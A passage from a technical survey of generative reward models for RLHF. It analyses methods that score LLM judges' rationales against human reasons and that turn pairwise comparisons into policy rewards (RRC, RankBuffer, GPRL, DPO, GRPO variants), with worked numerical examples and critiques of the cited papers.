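Of the 19 models tested, the best scored only about 0.4 on its reasons. o3-mini's average score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two chose the preferred answer about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on reasons.

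The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching ($R^2$ = 0.983). The ranking of the judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order). The matching therefore seems stable, but it is hard to say whether a score of 0.4 is poor without knowing how well one group of annotators would recover another group's points. Careful readers can find different faults in the same story, so a judge with five valid reasons may miss most of the points on the list.

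The lists also leave out much of what people like about a text, because GPT-5 was told to keep only problems and errors and to discard subjective comments. If a reader preferred a lighthouse story because its ending was moving, that reason would probably not make the list, and a judge that gave it would get no credit.

### Multiplying the reasons by the verdict

Wang and colleagues also turn the comparison with human reasons into a training reward. The judge writes its reasons in order of importance, and the reward for them is their average precision:

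$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. The final reward is $R_{\text{reasons}}$ if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose annotators gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. After the first reason, one out of one has matched, and after the third, two out of three have. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the second and third reasons had matched instead, the reward for a right verdict would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, so the reward is higher when the judge puts the important reasons first.

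The judge now gets no reward for a right verdict, even a lucky guess, unless at least one of its reasons matches a human reason. The judge can also learn from a group in which every verdict is right, because the reasons still differ. One weakness is that extra reasons at the end of the list never lower the reward. The team set no limit on the list's length during training, so a judge could add reasons to raise its chance of a match.

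The team trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes with GRPO on the HelpSteer3 data, once with this reward and once with a reward based on the verdict alone. They then used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train policies, which they tested on Arena-Hard v2.

| Test | Verdict only (%) | Reasons and verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0 | 79.1 |
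| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Policy on Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Policy on Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The judge's rationale consistency was 25% before this training. The combined reward raised it to 37%, while the verdict-only reward lowered it to 21%. With the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. On the creative-writing comparisons, however, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline. It raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while the verdict-only reward lowered it to 16.8%.

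The policy's gain on creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the intervals for the hard prompts overlap. Wang and colleagues think the creative-writing gain comes from requirements in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which a careful judge can check. If so, the policy may have become better at following instructions without writing more enjoyable stories.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *R-Align*. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, that share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

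Their alternative reward is 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale contains the key points of a reference rationale. It reduced the larger judge's share of wrong reasons to 29.2%. Policies trained with that judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, while those trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, policy results correlated much more strongly with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons (0.92 to 0.96) than with accuracy (0.22 to 0.38). These correlations come from only a few closely related judges.

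Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and decided which rationales matched them, so the measure may favour judges that reason like Gemini. Lai and colleagues accept that one verdict can have several valid justifications, but they consider this a minor problem because strong models rarely fail the check. However, Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest failure rate, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Agreement between language models also doesn't show that people would give the same reasons.

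### Learning from written critiques

A judge can guess a verdict far more easily than a policy can guess the answer to a maths problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, looked for such guessing by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 with 44%. Correct answers to maths problems very rarely came with invalid reasoning. This difference supports the argument that verdicts are easier to guess, although some critiques may have counted as flawed only because they made different points from the human ones.

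The human critique makes the check much more reliable. In a small test, the team labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not. GPT-5-mini agreed with these labels 49% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those of the human critique.

In training, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1. A right verdict also earns a bonus $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, if the critique is similar enough to the human one. The measure of similarity is the F1 score. If $m$ of the judge's $a$ points match $m$ of the annotator's $b$ points, then

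$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

The bonus requires an F1 score above 0.5. If two of the judge's three points match two of the four human points, the score is 4/7 = 0.57, and the judge gets the bonus. If the judge adds three points that don't match, the score falls to 4/10 = 0.40, and it loses the bonus. The team first tried recall, the share of human points recovered, but that led the judge to write far too many critiques. With F1, the judge began to repeat the same critique when trained for longer, so the team had the comparing model check for repetition first.

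This reward still gives a lucky guess 1 point, unlike the product of reasons and verdict. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of $\lambda$ matters only when a group contains both right and wrong verdicts.

Most preference datasets have no critiques. Of the 164,000 pairs in the full training set, only those from HelpSteer3 had them. Giving the bonus on those pairs and the plain reward on all others worked worse than using no bonus at all. The team therefore trained a second reward model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus. Each training step goes as follows:

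1. The judge writes judgements of pairs with and without human critiques.
2. GPT-5-mini compares the judge's critiques with the human ones where these exist, which gives the rewards for those pairs.
3. MetaRM, a scalar model, learns to predict these rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts the bonus for right verdicts on the remaining pairs.
5. GRPO updates the judge with both sets of rewards.

The third step has to continue throughout training, because a fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. In an experiment on HelpSteer3, the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. The whole method adds 26% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

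The critique reward raised this judge's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match its own row of results.) On LitBench, a test of creative writing, accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 65.8%. Wang and colleagues also trained one policy with this judge and another with a verdict-only judge, each for 100 steps. Four language models then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2. On average, the policy trained with the critique-rewarded judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and it gave shorter answers.

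### Self-training

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses human explanations only to train a model that writes more of them. This 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 40,500 comparisons with human explanations. Given two answers and their preference label, it learned to justify the label. It then wrote justifications for a million labelled pairs that had none, and the judge learned from these to produce both a justification and a verdict.

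To avoid stock phrases, the team sampled several justifications for each pair and ranked them with the score

$$-\frac{\log P(z \mid \text{pair and label})}{\log P(z)}$$

where $z$ is the justification. Higher scores are better. Suppose a justification has a log-probability of −50 given the pair and −100 without it. Its score is −0.5. A vague one such as "A is clearer and more helpful" might have −50 and −55, for a score of −0.91, because it would fit almost any pair.

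Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 unlabelled pairs. The judge labelled each pair several times, and the majority verdict became the label if the judge was confident enough. The other model then wrote the justifications, and the judge trained on the enlarged dataset. Finally, the judge trained on the original human explanations.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative judge trained on the same labelled data. But GRAM-R² scored only 69.8% when tested in *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Much of this gap may come from the test set-up, since another judge, RewardAnything-8B, scored 71.7% in that paper and 83.1% in the Qwen team's *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

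*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human reasons and replaces the preference label with the judge's own votes. The judge evaluates each pair eight times, and a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The average vote is added to the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum gives the new label. Suppose five of eight judgements favour A, averaging +0.25, and the earlier labels were B, B and A, averaging −0.33. The sum is −0.08, so the new label is B. The three judgements for B then earn a reward of +1, and the five for A earn −1.

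The earlier labels keep the target from shifting with every change in the judge's verdicts. Without them, an 8-billion-parameter judge's average over five benchmarks fell from 73.5% to 70.4%, slightly below its 70.9% before training. The same model trained on human labels reached 72.5%. Liang and colleagues describe their method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to remove training pairs on which all eight of the judge's verdicts were already right.

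Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share, and here that error also becomes the label. The earlier labels come from the same judge, so they would probably contain the same error, and training would strengthen it.

In the experiment, the share of correct labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Retraining without the wrongly labelled pairs gave an average of 73.3%, almost the same as before, so the errors seem to have lowered overall accuracy very little. There could still be a consistent preference for, say, longer stories that doesn't show up in that average.

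ConsistRM also rewards agreement between critiques. A judgement that matches the label gets an extra 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the others in the group. When all eight judgements match the label, their rewards differ only by this bonus, and GRPO's normalisation gives that small difference as much effect as a large one. On such pairs, the judge learns only to write critiques like its usual ones, even if an unusual critique contains the best reason. Still, adding the bonus raised the average from 72.2% to 73.5%, and also rewarding the least similar critiques made a smaller judge worse.

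### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

A judge may reach its verdict while reading the pair and then write reasons to fit. If so, better reasons would make its judgements more convincing but its verdicts no more reliable, and only the verdict becomes a reward in policy training. GRAM-R² learned from justifications written to fit a given verdict, since the model that produced them already had the label.

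A judge's finished rationale usually determines its verdict, but when the Qwen team rewarded only the rationale, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted it. The team therefore kept the verdict in the reward.

DeCert, a method from Sun and colleagues, scores a judge's rationale without needing a reference rationale. It gives three ratings from 0 to 1: whether the rationale's claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verified claims support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three ratings. Ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give 0.43, while a plain average would give 0.63. Language models do much of this checking, so their errors can affect the scores.

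When all the judgements sampled for a pair of responses are right, the judge learns to prefer the judgement with the best rationale over the one with the worst. Adding these examples to verdict-only training raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that a judge got right in both response orders from 39.1% to 42.6%. Both judgements in each example have the same verdict, so the gain must come from differences in their rationales.

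Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judge's reasons depend on the evidence. In each of 1,000 pairs, they changed an important point in one answer, for instance by correcting an error. After DeCert training, their Llama-based judge updated its assessment of that point in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. The trained judge's reasons therefore respond more to what the answers contain. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how the judge reaches its decision, since a change in the answers could affect the reasons and the verdict separately. A more direct test would change a reason in the rationale, leave the answers alone, and see whether the verdict changes.

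## Turning comparisons into rewards for the policy

Many judges work best when they compare two answers, but a verdict such as "A is better" only ranks the pair, and GRPO needs a separate reward for each answer. The judge's token probabilities are a poor source for these rewards because they collapse once the judge has written a rationale. The alternative is to compute the rewards from the comparisons themselves.

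Suppose the policy writes four lighthouse stories and the judge compares every pair. Story A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Subtracting the mean from each win rate and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The verdicts may also form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the group contains only these three stories, each has one win, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If all three also beat D, their advantages are +0.58 each and D's is −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid stories like D but not which of the others to prefer. A cycle can come from random errors in close comparisons, or from plot deciding one comparison and style another.

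### Comparing with one reference answer

The simplest scheme compares every answer with the same reference answer, which takes one judge call per answer. The online shopping company Shopee used it for open-ended tasks when training its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. The policy's answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge rates it better than the reference or about equal, and 0 if the judge rates it worse. Without the option of a tie, the judge would have to pick a winner between equally good answers, and the reward would depend on chance. Shopee added 6,000 tied pairs to the judge's training data to teach it to recognise ties.

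Comparing each story with a single reference only sorts the stories into two groups. If the reference's quality lies between that of B and C, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A gets no more credit than B. Once the policy has improved so much that all four stories beat the reference, they all get the same reward and their advantages are zero.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare each answer with a reference drawn at random from the same group. They had considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy would soon have surpassed it. Their judge compares the two answers and scores each from 0 to 10. An answer that scores higher than the reference gets +1, and any other answer gets −1. The researchers use these values directly as the advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

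The rewards in a single step depend heavily on which story is drawn as the reference. If it is C, then A and B get +1 and D gets −1. If it is A, the other three all get −1, even though B is a good story. Over many draws, excluding those where a story is itself the reference, A averages +1, B +1/3, C −1/3 and D −1. Each average is twice the story's win rate minus 1. A random reference therefore gives the same signal on average as comparing all pairs, with three judge calls instead of six but much more noise.

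To limit the effect of extreme references, Jia and colleagues discard a prompt when its results are too one-sided, which for 16 answers means that the numbers of +1s and −1s differ by ten or more. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the filter would discard the prompt and waste its judge calls whenever the reference was one of the four best or three worst answers, which would happen 44% of the time.

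The judge agreed with human preferences on creative writing only 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for a scalar model trained on far more data, but it still produced the better policy. Starting from Qwen3-32B-Base, training with the judge produced a policy that scored 3.84 on the team's own writing test, while training with GRPO and the scalar model produced one that scored 2.83. The policy trained with the scalar model wrote answers that were 45% longer, with seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Some of its output became unreadable during training, yet that policy got the highest score of any model on WritingBench, a public test.

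The advantage was smaller when both policies started from a model that could already write well, with scores of 3.93 and 3.69. In a human comparison on 166 prompts, the policy trained with the judge won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not account for all of the gains.

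### Circles and full tournaments

Comparing every pair in a group of $m$ answers takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls to the judge, which is 6 for four answers and 120 for sixteen. For its Nemotron 3 Nano model, Nvidia arranged sixteen answers in a circle and had the judge compare each with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which helps counter position bias.

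Counting wins would work badly in a circle, because an answer's count depends on its neighbours. Suppose A is the best answer, followed by B, C and D. If they are arranged in the order A, B, C, D, then A wins twice, B and C once each, and D never. If the order is A, C, B, D, then A and B both win twice, and C and D never win.

Nvidia therefore uses scores instead. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, its judge rates each answer's helpfulness, here from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking $s_r$ from 1 to 6, with low numbers favouring the first answer. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, before a correction for length. The ranking matters only when the two helpfulness scores are equal:

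$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If both stories score 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. Oddly, two stories with equal scores end up three points apart, while stories that score 4 and 3 with the same ranking stay one point apart.

For a later model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia returned to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal, and combined the scores in the same way. With 128 prompts per step and sixteen answers to each, this raises the number of comparisons per step from 2,048 to 15,360. This stage of training lasted only about 30 steps, which limited the total computation. The two models differ in too many other ways for their results to show whether the extra comparisons helped.

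### Ranking-Based Reward Construction

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Ranking-Based Reward Construction (RRC), which uses the judge only to rank answers. They set two requirements for a good reward. The first is order preservation, meaning that a better answer gets a higher reward. The second is margin awareness, meaning that the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality. The reason for the second requirement is that GRPO would then behave as if it knew the true quality $q$. If the reward is $r = bq + d$ with $b > 0$, the advantage is

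$$\frac{(bq_i + d) - (b\,\mathrm{mean}(q) + d)}{b\,\mathrm{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \mathrm{mean}(q)}{\mathrm{std}(q)}$$

In one version of RRC, the judge compares all pairs in the group, and an answer's reward is its number of wins times a factor of 0.1. GRPO would normally cancel this factor, but when the policy reasons before answering, it also gets a reward of 1 for using the right format, so the factor determines how much winning counts relative to format. With eight answers, winning every comparison earns 0.7. Results were stable for factors between 0.05 and 0.5 and got worse above 1. The paper attributes this to amplified noise, but a likelier explanation is that the format reward became too small, relative to the reward for winning, to matter.

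Since a single verdict can be wrong, the judge can also compare each pair eight times, and the majority decides the winner. The vote counts also help resolve cycles. The Kemeny rule, from voting theory, chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The order A > B > C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, and the next best order, C > A > B, contradicts 10.

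Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, so instead of checking them all, RRC accepts the verdict with the widest vote margin first, then the next widest, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle. An answer's reward then depends on how many others it outranks. A outranks two stories, B outranks one and C outranks none, so the cycle now produces a reward signal. If readers' preferences really are circular, though, this ranking is artificial. On AlpacaEval2, the correction added 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

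The other version compares each answer with a fixed set of anchors, which are answers written in advance by a reference policy. The reward is the number of anchors the answer beats, again multiplied by 0.1. Wang and colleagues argue that anchors from the current policy would improve during training, so the reward for the same answer would keep falling. However, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a fall shared by all the answers has no effect. It matters more that some anchors lie between the answers in quality, since only those anchors can give them different rewards. Once the policy beats all the fixed anchors, its answers all get the same reward.

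The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce computation, but they did not reduce the number of comparisons at the settings it used. The table counts each comparison once, so judging each pair in both orders would double every figure.

| Scheme | Calls for $m$ answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outside reference | $m$ | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reference drawn from the group | $m-1$ | 3 | 7 | 15 |
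| Circle | $m$ | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs | $m(m-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors | $8m$ | 32 | 64 | 128 |

The paper says that the number of comparisons needed to cover all pairs of $m$ answers grows like $m \log m$, but its own formula grows like $m^2$. Comparing each answer with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ comparisons, which is fewer only if $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$. For eight answers, that means at most three anchors, but the main experiments used eight. With eight votes per comparison, using anchors needed 512 calls per prompt, compared with 224 for all pairs.

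The next table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter judges and policies that reasoned before answering.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 (%) | ArenaHard v2 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes and cycle correction | 40.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Anchors beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
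| Anchors beaten, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The largest gain on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8% to 41.3%, came from anchors with voting, which doesn't use the Kemeny rule. With 805 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the four ranking methods is uncertain. The anchor versions also finished training sooner despite needing more than twice as many comparisons, which is puzzling. Preparing the anchors in advance can't explain the difference, because the slower version uses no anchors.

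Extra judging alone doesn't account for the improvement. With 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang and colleagues gave the older method as many judge calls as RRC. It scored 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC scored 36.4% using wins within the group and 35.8% using anchors. The gains were smaller for policies that answered without reasoning first. With the larger judges, those policies' scores rose from 32.3% to between 34.6% and 35.2%, and voting made little difference.

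### Whether win counts measure quality gaps

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts are aware of margins, because a much better answer beats more rivals. This isn't true when a consistent judge compares all pairs in a group. The best of four stories then always has three wins, the next two, and so on, however large or small the differences are. Suppose three stories are almost equally good and the last one is bad:

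| Story | True quality | Wins | Advantage from wins | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 3 | +1.34 | +0.61 |
| B | 8.9 | 2 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| C | 8.8 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.54 |
| D | 2.0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

With win counts, training makes C less probable, although it is nearly as good as A.

Average win counts would better reflect the true gaps if the judge were unsure about close comparisons. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and each of them to D 99% of the time. The average win counts are 2.14, 1.99, 1.84 and 0.03. But majority voting makes the slightly preferred response win more reliably, which moves the counts back toward even spacing, and the cycle correction makes the spacing exactly even. Since voting still improved most of the results, getting the order right seems to have mattered more than getting the gaps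 right.

Anchors can better measure gaps in quality between answers. If answers A and B each beat seven of eight anchors, C beats six and D beats none, only D gets a much lower reward. This works as long as the anchors cover the quality range of the policy's answers.

### Reusing earlier comparisons

*RankBuffer* (2026) saves comparisons by keeping an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt. In the main experiment, the list started with four answers from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers. The method ranks each new group as follows:

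1. The judge reads the whole list together with one new answer and says where in the order the answer belongs. It does this separately for each new answer.
2. If two or more new answers fall into the same gap, the judge ranks them against each other in a single call.
3. A program joins these results into one ranking and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.
4. The program updates the list. An answer better than all the anchors becomes the new top anchor, and one worse than all of them becomes the new bottom anchor. If three or more answers fall into the same inner gap, the middle one becomes an anchor. Inner anchors that attract no new answers for three passes through the data drop out.

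Suppose A is better than every anchor, B and C fall into the same gap, and D falls into another. The judge needs four calls to place the stories and one to compare B with C. For eight answers, it needs 8 to 12 calls, and in the experiment it averaged about 9 per group. In the same experiment, RRC averaged 26 calls when comparing all pairs and 55 with seven anchors, so the anchor version again needed more calls.

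| Reward | Average of four benchmarks | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 10 | 53.1 | 31.4 | 25.0 |
| RRC with seven anchors | 51.6 | 218.9 | – |
| RRC with all pairs | 57.7 | 104.0 | 200.8 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36.9 | 88.8 |

The table omits one token count because the paper gives the same total for both versions of RRC, probably by mistake. RankBuffer needed only slightly more calls than separate scoring but three and a half times as many tokens, because every placement call includes the anchors' text. The judge does rely on that text, since the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.8 to 51.9 when the judge was given only the anchors' labels.

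RankBuffer spaces its rewards evenly even when the gaps in quality are uneven, yet these rewards produced a better policy than scores the same judge gave to each answer separately. Separate scores often cluster or tie, which seems to have done more harm than the inaccurate spacing. But the model that judged the answers in training also scored the benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from the policy fitting that model's scoring tendencies more closely.

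RRC's anchor version did worst in this table, although it did best in the original RRC paper. *RankBuffer* used fixed anchors from Nectar, while the RRC paper used answers from a reference policy. The policy may have become better than the fixed anchors, a problem Jia and colleagues feared with old references. RankBuffer's score fell by 2.3 points when its list stopped changing after the first pass through the data. But when the list started with the policy's own answers, the frozen version did slightly better than the updated one, at 56.5 against 55.3.

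### Keeping several dimensions of preference

All these methods reduce a comparison to a winner or a few scores before the policy learns from it. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), from Umer and colleagues, keeps several dimensions of quality separate for longer. Its reward model represents an answer by several pairs of numbers, one pair for each dimension. The model writes no text, so it is not a generative judge.

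Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. For arrows of length 1 at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the score of answer $i$ against answer $j$ in that dimension is

$$s(i,j) = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Suppose the arrows for stories A, B and C point to 240°, 120° and 0°. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.87, a cycle that one score per story can't represent. To compare two answers, the model adds up their scores in all dimensions, with weights that depend on the prompt.

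To train the policy, GPRL averages each answer's scores against the rest of the group, separately in each dimension. In the cycle, every story's average is (0.87 − 0.87)/2 = 0, so the policy still gets no signal. This is reasonable, because none of the three stories is best.

GPRL then normalises each dimension separately, as GRPO does with a single reward, and adds up the weighted results. Suppose four stories average +0.8, 0, 0 and −0.8 in one dimension, and −0.08, 0, 0 and +0.08 in another. Adding these numbers directly would put the first story far ahead. After separate normalisation, the first story gets +1.41 in the first dimension and −1.41 in the second, and the last story gets the reverse, so both total zero if the weights are equal. A policy therefore can't gain much by exaggerating one quality at the expense of the rest. However, a dimension with only tiny, random differences can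 count as much as one with large differences.

A monitor also tracks how much each dimension contributes to the variation among answers. If one dimension's share rises too far above its initial level, the program reduces that dimension's weight and increases the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPRL and with GRPO, using reward models of the same size trained on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length, the GPRL policy scored 56.5% and the policy trained with GRPO and a scalar reward model scored 41.9%. The GPRL policy's answers were also shorter. The monitor added 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five.

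GPRL scored 44.2% with only one dimension. One dimension is enough to represent a cycle, so most of the gain over the scalar model came from keeping three dimensions separate. The training method also has to make use of them. When Umer and colleagues used the same kind of reward model with an older method that combines the dimensions, the policy scored 39.5%, compared with 42.6% with a scalar model. They tested only one base policy and one preference dataset, so three dimensions may not be the best number for others.

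### Training directly on comparisons

It is also possible to skip the reward for each answer and compute the advantages from the comparisons. Hong and colleagues do this with Think-RM, their judge that writes long rationales. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the judge says which is better and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3. This gives a number $d_{ij}$, which is positive if answer $i$ is better and negative if answer $j$ is. For a group of $G$ answers, the advantage is

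$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

If the comparisons are consistent, so that every $d_{ij}$ equals the score difference $r_i - r_j$, this equals GRPO's advantage computed with the sample standard deviation. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D by 1 each, A beats C and B beats D by 2 each, and A beats D by 3. The advantages are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, the same as for scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

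When the comparisons contradict one another and nearly form a cycle, the formula gives small advantages, so they have little effect on the policy. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 2. The sums are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. GRPO's usual normalisation would give advantages of +1, 0 and −1, as large as for a clear ranking. Hong and colleagues' formula gives +0.17, 0 and −0.17 because the large contradictory values remain in the denominator.

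Some versions of the judge only name a winner. For these, the strength of the preference is 1 divided by the length of the rationale, on the assumption that long rationales indicate close comparisons. A verdict after 500 tokens counts four times as much as one after 2,000. The method needs a lot of computation because it compares all pairs and Think-RM's rationales are long. Hong and colleagues report that it produces better policies than a scalar model with ordinary rewards. Both the judge and the reward formula changed, so the improvement may not come from the formula.

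Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs neither rewards nor advantages. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model. The policy $\pi^*$ that best achieves this aim satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels. Replacing the rewards with the policy's own probabilities gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

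$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred story later rises by 2 and that of the rejected story falls by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even when the preferred story becomes less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected story falls more.

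Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the next update uses this pair. The method needs only the judge's verdict. A developer could also sample four stories and train on the best and the worst. The judge would compare A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. This takes four calls instead of the six needed to compare every pair.

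Online DPO shares some of the limits of win counts. If the judge produces a cycle and the policy trains on all three pairs, each story wins once and loses once, and the updates initially cancel. The loss also treats a narrow win like a clear one, because it includes no measure of how much better the winning story was.

Both RRC and GPRL tested ordinary DPO. In the RRC experiments, it scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval2, while GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 33.2%. In the GPRL experiments, the figures were 40.3% and 41.9%. Both trained DPO on preference data instead of having a judge compare the policy's latest answers, so these results don't show how well online DPO would do.

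## Weighting and correcting rewards during policy training

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small gap between two scores counts as much as a large one. If a group contains two lighthouse stories, they get advantages of −1 and +1 whether their scores are 7.0 and 7.1 or 3 and 9. They produce no update only if their scores are exactly equal.

If the gap of 0.1 is random noise, the policy takes a full-sized step in a random direction. Such steps tend to cancel over many prompts, so they mainly slow training down. Consistent errors don't cancel, for example if the judge scores longer stories 0.1 too high. That error hardly matters when two stories really differ by six points, but it decides the whole update when they are equally good. It therefore matters more if the policy's answers become more alike during training.

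Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) ignores the size of the gaps between reward scores and keeps only the ranking within the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reward models learn from comparisons, so a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality for some answers and mean nothing for others. Using ranks limits the effect of one erratic score, but a story that scores only 0.1 higher than the next is still placed a full rank above it.

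Dr. GRPO, one of the variants tested in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), takes the opposite approach by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. Scores of 7.0 and 7.1 give advantages of ±0.05, while scores of 3 and 9 give ±3, sixty times as much.

Leaving out the division has two drawbacks. If a judge spreads its scores from 3 to 9 for stories but only from 7 to 8 for letters, the policy will learn mostly from the stories, even if the letters differ just as much in quality. The policy also learns less from rare successes. If only one of sixteen answers to a maths problem is right, the sizes of the advantages add up to 7.7 with the division, about half the total of 16 for an evenly split group. Without it, they add up to 1.9, less than a quarter of the evenly split group's 8. Dr. GRPO therefore suits rewards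 whose gaps mean the same thing on every prompt. Bradley–Terry scores come close to this, at least in theory, because a gap of one point always stands for the same odds. A one-point gap in a judge's marks out of ten may mean different things on different prompts.

### Weighting by confidence

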